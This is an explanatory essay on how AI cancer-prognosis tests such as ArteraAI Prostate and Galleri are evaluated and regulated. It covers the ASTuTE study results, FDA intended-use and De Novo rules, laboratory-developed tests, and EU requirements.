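ASTuTE is an Australian study of the Artera test in men with intermediate-risk prostate cancer who are about to have radiotherapy. It plans to enrol 800 men, and Wegener and colleagues' interim results, published in August 2026, cover the first 200. Each man and his doctor separately recorded whether they wanted short-term hormone therapy, then made a joint decision. They repeated both steps after receiving the test report, which gave the man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and whether hormone therapy was likely to help. The software stays locked throughout the study.

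The joint decision changed for 55 men, or 27.5% (interval 21.4% to 34.2%). Of these, 52 gave up hormone therapy and 3 took it up.

| | Men | Planned hormone therapy before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-positive | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Model-negative | 170 | 59 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 74 | 25 |

The test coincided with a large drop in planned hormone therapy. Wegener and colleagues warn that there was no control group, that doctors may behave differently in a study, and that the clinics worked in partnership with Artera. Patients were also less keen on the drug than their doctors from the start (30% against 46%), so a second conversation alone might have changed some decisions. More fundamentally, the main outcome counts any change, good or bad, and a report that labelled 85% of men negative at random would probably also have persuaded many of them to change their plans.

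Wegener and colleagues also report that 85.5% of final decisions agreed with the test. But 85% of the men were model-negative, so agreement would have been 85% even if every man had refused the drug.

Of the 30 men whom the test identified as likely to benefit, 17 went without hormone therapy. Most of them probably made a sensible choice, because their median ten-year risk of metastasis was only 2.5%. If hormone therapy has the hazard ratio of 0.34 seen in RTOG 9408, it would lower that risk to about 0.9%, preventing metastasis in roughly one man in 60. Among men with the same test result who chose hormone therapy, the median risk was 5.1%, and the therapy would prevent metastasis in about one in 30. Wegener and colleagues observe that when the report's prediction of benefit and its estimate of absolute risk pointed to different choices, people mostly went by the absolute risk.

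The software classified 15% of men as model-positive in ASTuTE, compared with 34% in RTOG 9408, although it applied the same fixed cut-off in both. Australian patients today may have different tumours from Americans in the 1990s, or differences in their slides may shift the score. Whatever the reason, the test now classifies a larger share of men as not needing the drug than it did in the trial that supports it.

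RTOG 0815 gives some cause for concern about model-negative men. In that trial, hormone therapy reduced the eight-year rate of distant metastases from 4.3% to 1.0%. In RTOG 9408, model-positive men accounted for about half of the metastases among men who had radiotherapy alone. If the same was true in RTOG 0815 and hormone therapy helped only model-positive men, it could have cut the rate by at most about half, to about 2.2%. The larger fall suggests that some model-negative men also benefited, although there were few metastases and chance may explain part of the fall.

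ASTuTE will probably not settle this. The researchers plan to use a national registry to check disease control and quality of life after about five years. With ten-year risks of around 2%, the 800 men would have only about 20 metastases in total, and the men who take hormone therapy will differ from those who don't.

A randomised trial could settle it, but assigning men to have the test or not would be inefficient. If the test changes treatment for 27.5% of men, the average difference between the groups is only 27.5% of the difference among those men, so the trial needs about 13 times as many patients as one that enrols only them (1 / 0.275²). A better design would test everyone and randomise only the men whose planned treatment conflicts with the result, such as the 59 model-negative men in ASTuTE who had intended to take hormone therapy. If 3% of such men would develop metastases with the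 drug, ruling out an extra 2 per 100 without it would take about 2,300 of them. Finding them would mean testing roughly 7,700 men, and the trial would then have to follow the 2,300 for ten years. Stored slides from RTOG 0815 could provide an answer much sooner.

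## What a product may claim, and what regulators ask for

Regulators judge a model against its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for and in which patients, so a company that claims less needs less evidence. Artera, for example, could offer its prostate software to American pathology laboratories without first showing that model-negative men can safely go without hormone therapy, because the FDA authorised the software for a different purpose.

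### How the intended use decides the evidence

A company with a locked model that scores prostate biopsy slides could sell the same score under any of three claims.

| Statement | Patients the study needs | What the study has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "Estimates the risk of metastasis within ten years" | Men like those who will have the test, followed for ten years | Predicted risks match observed ones |
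| "Identifies men who benefit more from hormone therapy" | Men whom a trial randomised to have the drug or not | The drug's effect differs between high and low scorers |
| "Identifies men who can safely go without hormone therapy" | A large number of low scorers from such a trial | Going without the drug causes no more than a small number of extra metastases, fixed in advance |

The model and its AUC are the same in every row. The last statement is the hardest to support, since a trial can fail to find a benefit in low scorers simply because few of them had metastases.

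The intended use also specifies which patients the product is for. If a company validates its score in men over 55, it has no evidence for a man of 48. American doctors may still use the product for him on their own judgement, but the company may not promote it for that use.

Doctors can still act on a product's result when its claim is modest. If a man's report shows a high risk of metastasis, his doctor will lean towards hormone therapy. The company has then influenced his treatment without having to study whether that treatment works.

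### What the FDA authorised for ArteraAI Prostate

The FDA (2025) issued its order for ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025, about eight months after Artera applied through De Novo, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no similar product on the market. The software analyses scanned biopsy slides from men who have not yet had treatment. It gives the ten-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions" alongside other clinical facts. The men must be 55 or older, have no known metastases, and be candidates for surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular checks with treatment only if the cancer progresses).

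The order contains no claim that the software predicts benefit from hormone therapy. It mentions drug treatment only in describing eligible men, who may have radiotherapy "with or without systemic therapy". But Artera also sells a laboratory test with almost the same name, and a brochure Artera issued in May 2025 does make that claim.

| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Prostate Test |
|---|---|---|
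| What it is | Software for pathology laboratories | A service from Artera's laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida |
| Inputs | Scanned slides | Scanned slides and clinical data |
| Ten-year risks of metastasis and death from prostate cancer | Yes | Yes |
| Benefit from short-term hormone therapy | No | Yes, for men at intermediate risk |
| Advice on active surveillance or on adding the drug abiraterone | No | Yes, for some risk groups |
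| FDA authorisation | Yes | No |

The inputs in the table come from the brochure and a later FDA document. In that document, the FDA describes the authorised software as image analysis and doesn't list clinical variables for it, as it does for Artera's breast product. The two prostate products may therefore differ in their models as well as their claims, and evidence for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

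Artera separated them in its announcement of the authorisation, and the brochure states at the end that the FDA has not cleared or approved the laboratory test. But a doctor who hears that the FDA authorised "ArteraAI Prostate" could easily assume that the authorisation covers the hormone-therapy result, which is why many doctors would order the test.

### The special controls

A De Novo order also sets conditions, called special controls, for every later product of the same type. Here the type is software that analyses digital images to estimate prognosis in people already diagnosed with cancer. The FDA requires makers to provide:

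- clinical data showing that the product performs as its intended use requires, from patients who represent the intended population and whose data played no part in development
- an analysis of "relevant population groups" within those data
- a description of the training, tuning and test data, with training data that cover the conditions the product is likely to meet, such as different sites, patient demographics and difficult cases
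- evidence that the product gives consistent results on repeated use
- a label that explains the inputs, the outputs and who should use them, and tells doctors to combine the result with a complete standard evaluation
- a label that describes situations in which the product may fail or perform worse than expected, and any limitations of the development data

The last requirement doesn't oblige every maker to name a subpopulation, since the FDA gives poor image quality and "certain subpopulations" only as examples of such situations. The FDA also sets no minimum size for the subgroups that makers have to analyse. Artera met the requirement for its breast product with results by race that included only 63 African American patients in the high-risk category, too few to show whether the score works for them. A maker can therefore find no clear problem in a small group and have nothing to put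 on the label. Requiring makers to state how large a performance gap their study could have detected would close this loophole.

These controls address whether the data capture real differences between patients and whether the model still works for new patients. They don't require evidence that those differences change which care is best, or that patients do better when their doctors use the software. The requirements match the claim when the maker says only that the software estimates prognosis.

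The FDA can ask for more specific warnings. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026), the agency approved SimpleScreen CRC, Freenome's blood test for colorectal cancer, on 24 July 2026. The approval order records Freenome's agreement to display prominently that the test has limited detection of stage I cancer, the earliest invasive stage. The test detected 57% of these cancers, or 64% after adjustment to the age and sex mix of the US population. Doctors can use this warning because it gives both the group and the size of the shortfall.

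### Changing a product after authorisation

A model that is changed after validation may no longer perform as it did then. In the United States, a maker normally has to file a new application before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change to the intended use. An exception is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the tests that each one must pass. The regulator reviews the plan with the product, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

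Artera's plan for the prostate software covers only additional slide scanners that the FDA has already cleared. The plan for ArteraAI Breast covers scanners and file formats. According to the FDA, to add a scanner for the breast product, Artera adds it to the upload page, checks the information attached to the scanner's image files, converts the files if necessary, repeats the validation it did for the first scanner and updates the label. The model stays locked. Artera could not use either plan to retrain the model on new patients or to add a claim about hormone therapy. Other makers' plans can include retraining, which is riskier because it can change every patient's result.

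Switching to a new scanner could change the risk category of a patient near the cut-off. For Artera's test of 50 breast cancer samples, the FDA published each sample's average score on two types of scanner. The two lists appear to number the samples the same way. If so, three of the 50 usually fell into a different risk category depending on the scanner. One was high risk in 13 of 15 scans on the Philips scanner and low risk in all 15 on the Leica. Another sample's average score fell from 39.7 on the Philips to 31.0 on the Leica, just above the apparent cut-off of 30. Artera deliberately included samples near the cut-off, so the share of ordinary patients affected should be smaller. The FDA's summary mentions acceptance criteria for new scanners but doesn't give the numbers, so doctors can't tell how much disagreement between scanners is allowed.

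Differences between product versions can also matter when a company applies for approval. Grail ran two large studies with an earlier version of Galleri, its blood test that looks for many cancers at once. *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (Perrone and Neergaard, 2026) reports that the FDA considers the current version a completely different product. Grail used the new version to retest frozen blood it had kept from the studies' participants. Retesting stored samples, as Artera did with slides, is a sensible way to connect old outcomes to a new test, but here it assumes that freezing doesn't change what the test detects.

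### Clearance by comparison

Once a De Novo order exists, makers of later products can use a shorter route called 510(k), which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Artera used its prostate software as the comparator for ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared in 2026.

The prostate cancer software analyses needle biopsies and sorts men into three risk groups, while the breast cancer software analyses surgical tissue and three clinical facts and sorts patients into two. The FDA treated them as equivalent because both are software that estimates prognosis from stained slides. Equivalence means that the same type of claim and the same controls apply, not that the products are equally accurate. The special controls still required Artera to validate the breast model, which it did on 1,271 patients with breast cancer.

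TumorSight Risk makes a similar claim from a different kind of image, MRI. The Cancer Letter's *FDA clears TumorSight Risk, an AI-powered, MRI-derived breast cancer recurrence risk assessment* (23 October 2026) calls it a prognostic tool. A woman with a high result is therefore more likely than others to have her cancer return, but a high result doesn't show that stronger treatment would help her more.

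The maker, SimBioSys, already had a product that did a much simpler job with the same scans. FDA's *TumorSight Viz* (2024) classes it as a system for managing and processing medical images, and SimBioSys (2025) describes how it turns breast MRI into 3D views for planning surgery. A company can check such a view against the tumour the surgeon removes, but to check a recurrence risk it has to know what happened to patients years later.

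### Companion diagnostics

If a drug is safe and effective only in patients with a certain marker, the FDA calls the test for that marker a companion diagnostic. In 1998, for example, the FDA approved the drug trastuzumab together with a test for HER2, a protein on some breast cancers. Under the drug's label, doctors select patients by testing. Usually the drug's trials supply the evidence, and the test maker shows that its product picks out the same patients as the test used in those trials.

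Many of these trials enrolled only patients with the marker, so they can't show that the drug fails in patients without it. Regulators accept this when there is a strong biological reason to expect no benefit without the marker. They are less able to rely on such a reason when a neural network computes a score from a slide, because nobody knows what the network's features measure.

Hormone therapy for prostate cancer doesn't fit the companion model well either. Doctors have prescribed the drugs without a selection test for decades, so no drug company needs Artera's test to get its product approved. If Artera asked the FDA to authorise the hormone-therapy claim, it would probably have to rely on its own analysis of RTOG 9408, where the effect of hormone therapy differed between model-positive and model-negative men, and on any second trial in which it could test the model.

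In November 2025 the FDA proposed moving many DNA- and RNA-based companion diagnostics for cancer drugs out of its highest risk class. Later makers could then use the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with a product already on the market. Two tests for the same mutation are fairly easy to compare, because a laboratory can check whether they agree on the same samples. AI scores are harder to compare, since they have no agreed target and two accurate models can disagree about many patients.

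### Laboratory-developed tests

Artera can sell the hormone-therapy result without FDA review because its test is a laboratory-developed test, meaning a single laboratory designs, makes and uses it. The FDA long considered such tests medical devices but usually chose not to enforce its device rules for them. That policy made sense when a hospital laboratory devised a test for a few local patients, but it became harder to defend once companies began receiving samples by mail from across the country.

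In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in its requirements for laboratory-developed tests over four years. Laboratories sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that laboratories provide professional services, not devices. The FDA restored the earlier text of its regulations in September 2025. Reuters reported that Galleri and Abbott's rival test, Cancerguard, were still on sale as laboratory-developed tests without FDA approval in August 2026.

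American laboratories still need certification under a federal law, CLIA. Inspectors check staff, equipment and quality control, including whether a test reliably measures what it is supposed to. They don't check, before a test is sold, whether its result predicts what the company says it does. New York State reviews many of these tests itself, but most states don't.

The court's reasoning doesn't cover software that a company sells for other laboratories to run. So the same company can need the FDA's permission to sell a hospital laboratory software that estimates risk, but not to report a much stronger claim about treatment from its own laboratory.

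Insurers and guideline committees therefore do some of the checking that the FDA does for other products. According to Artera's brochure, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines recommend Artera's test, and Medicare patients pay nothing for it. Insurers and committees do ask about clinical utility, but they act after the test is on sale, and patients who pay for themselves can ignore their decisions. Approval still has commercial value. For Galleri, which usually costs patients $700 or more, it would open the way to wider insurance coverage.

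### Galleri and the word "early"

The Galleri blood test detects patterns of chemical tags, called methylation, on DNA fragments and predicts where in the body a cancer may be. Grail has sold it since 2021 and applied in January 2026 for premarket approval, the FDA's most stringent review of a device. FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) gives the proposed intended use as screening "for the early detection of multiple types of cancer" in adults aged 50 and over.

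On 23 September 2026, ten outside experts advised the FDA on Grail's multicancer detection blood test. They agreed unanimously that it is safe, voted 6–4 that it is effective, and voted 7–2, with one abstention, that its probable benefits outweigh its risks (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*). But they objected to the term "early detection" because Grail had not shown that the test was effective for that purpose, according to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). Victor van Berkel, who voted yes, said the vote was perhaps "hopeful rather than an accurate one".

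The dispute over one word follows from the evidence. The application uses data from 25,490 participants in an American study and more than 70,000 in the UK trial's intervention arm (Targeted Oncology, 2026). In the UK data, about two-thirds of people with a positive result had cancer, and the test detected about 30% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year. At those rates, for every 100 such cancers, the test would find about 30, miss about 70 and give about 15 false positives. In the American study, 173 of the 287 people with a positive result (60%) had cancer.

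These figures support a claim that the test detects some cancers. A claim about early detection needs a comparison with people who didn't have the test, because a test can find many tumours without finding them sooner than doctors would have. The UK trial, which enrolled 140,000 people, included that comparison and did not show a statistically significant reduction in late-stage cancers, its main goal. The result doesn't prove that Galleri has no effect, but it is the most direct evidence on the question, and Perrone and Neergaard report that the FDA's review left it out.

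The agency's position seems deliberate. According to the headline of The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026), the FDA said that clinical benefit "will not be considered for approval". The panel did vote on benefits and risks, so the FDA probably meant that it would not require proof of better outcomes, such as fewer late-stage cancers or deaths. Dropping "early" would then make the claim match the data. But it would not help a patient decide whether to have the test, since few people want to know that they have cancer unless finding it sooner helps.

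The panel also wanted doctors to tell patients that Galleri doesn't replace mammograms or colonoscopies and that a negative result doesn't rule out cancer. Grail expects a decision in its favour early in 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

### The rules in the European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since May 2022, covers software that analyses blood or tissue. A separate regulation for medical devices covers software that reads mammograms or MRI scans. Both regulations set a product's risk class according to its intended use. Under the diagnostic regulation, cancer tests and companion diagnostics fall into class C, the second highest of four classes.

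| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a cancer test | The FDA | A notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated |
| Evidence for a diagnostic | Depends on the type of device and its claim | Link between the measurement and the disease, reliability of the measurement, and clinical performance |
| Companion diagnostics | FDA reviews the test alongside the drug | The notified body consults a medicines regulator |
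| A laboratory's own tests | No FDA review before sale | Hospitals may make their own under conditions, but not on an industrial scale |
| Planned changes to AI | Predetermined change control plan | The AI Act allows changes that the maker defined at the first assessment |

The difference is greatest for companies like Artera. The EU's diagnostic rules also cover commercial laboratories abroad that offer testing to people in the EU, so a company can't avoid them by analysing European samples in Florida. Tests that were on the market under the older, much laxer EU law have extra time to comply, and for class C tests that meet certain conditions the deadline is the end of 2028.

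The two systems are closer on clinical utility. The preamble to the EU regulation describes the benefit of a diagnostic as accurate medical information and notes that the patient's final outcome depends on the treatments available. A European maker therefore has to show that its test performs well for its stated purpose, but usually doesn't need a trial showing that patients live longer.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical software that needs a notified body's certificate. Makers must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, and check that their data represent the intended patients and don't contain harmful biases. Under the law as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that date to 2 August 2028, and in December 2025 proposed putting most of these requirements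 in the medical-device laws instead. Neither set of duties would require evidence that an AI product improves patients' outcomes.

### Evidence before sale or after it

People who want proof of clinical utility before sale can point to accurate products that changed little, such as the kidney transplant software that doctors seldom consulted. They also argue that selling a product first destroys the chance to get better evidence, because patients may refuse a trial that could deny them the treatment their result recommends. Grail had been selling Galleri for more than four years when its trial missed its main goal, and customers could still buy the test afterwards.

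Diana Zuckerman of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research told the Galleri panel that people with a negative result may put off seeing a doctor when symptoms appear. If one of them dies, nobody can say whether an earlier visit would have saved that person, so only a comparison of groups would show the harm from false reassurance.

Those who defend judging a test by its accuracy reply that its maker doesn't control what doctors do with the result or which treatments exist. Doctors already use cruder tools, such as the standard prostate risk groups, without a trial showing that they save lives, so replacing one with a better calibrated score can be an improvement. Trials also take so long that the product may be out of date when they end, as happened with an earlier version of Grail's test. Mylynda Massart, who spoke for Grail, argued that patients want the option of a test that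 looks for cancers with no screening programme.

The best example on this side is Oncotype DX, a gene test for breast cancer that has been sold as a laboratory-developed test since 2004. The TAILORx trial randomised 6,711 women with mid-range scores to hormone-blocking drugs with or without chemotherapy. In 2018 it showed that most of them could safely skip chemotherapy, although some women aged 50 or younger seemed to benefit from it. A rule requiring this trial before sale would have kept the test off the market for 14 years. But the example depends on somebody running the trial, and no law obliged the maker to do so. A public research programme sponsored TAILORx.

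The strength of each argument depends on what people will do with the result. A prognostic score that replaces a worse one can reasonably go on sale after good external validation. A claim that patients can go without an effective drug needs stronger evidence, because a mistake may lead to deaths and take ten years to appear. The objection about delay is also weaker here, because a company can often test such a claim on stored samples, as Artera did. Regulators could require this before sale wherever suitable samples exist. Screening healthy people is the hardest case, because a trial may need more than 100,000 participants, but screening also exposes many more people to false alarms and false reassurance.

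Approving a test on its accuracy first also requires monitoring that can detect the relevant harms. The FDA's conditions for SimpleScreen CRC include an annual report of the number of tests distributed, so that the agency can judge how common adverse events are. This works for devices that cause visible injuries, but it would miss a person who had a negative result, skipped a colonoscopy and learned of a tumour two years later, unless somebody linked the test result to the diagnosis and reported it. It also wouldn't show whether people who had the test did better than similar people who didn't.
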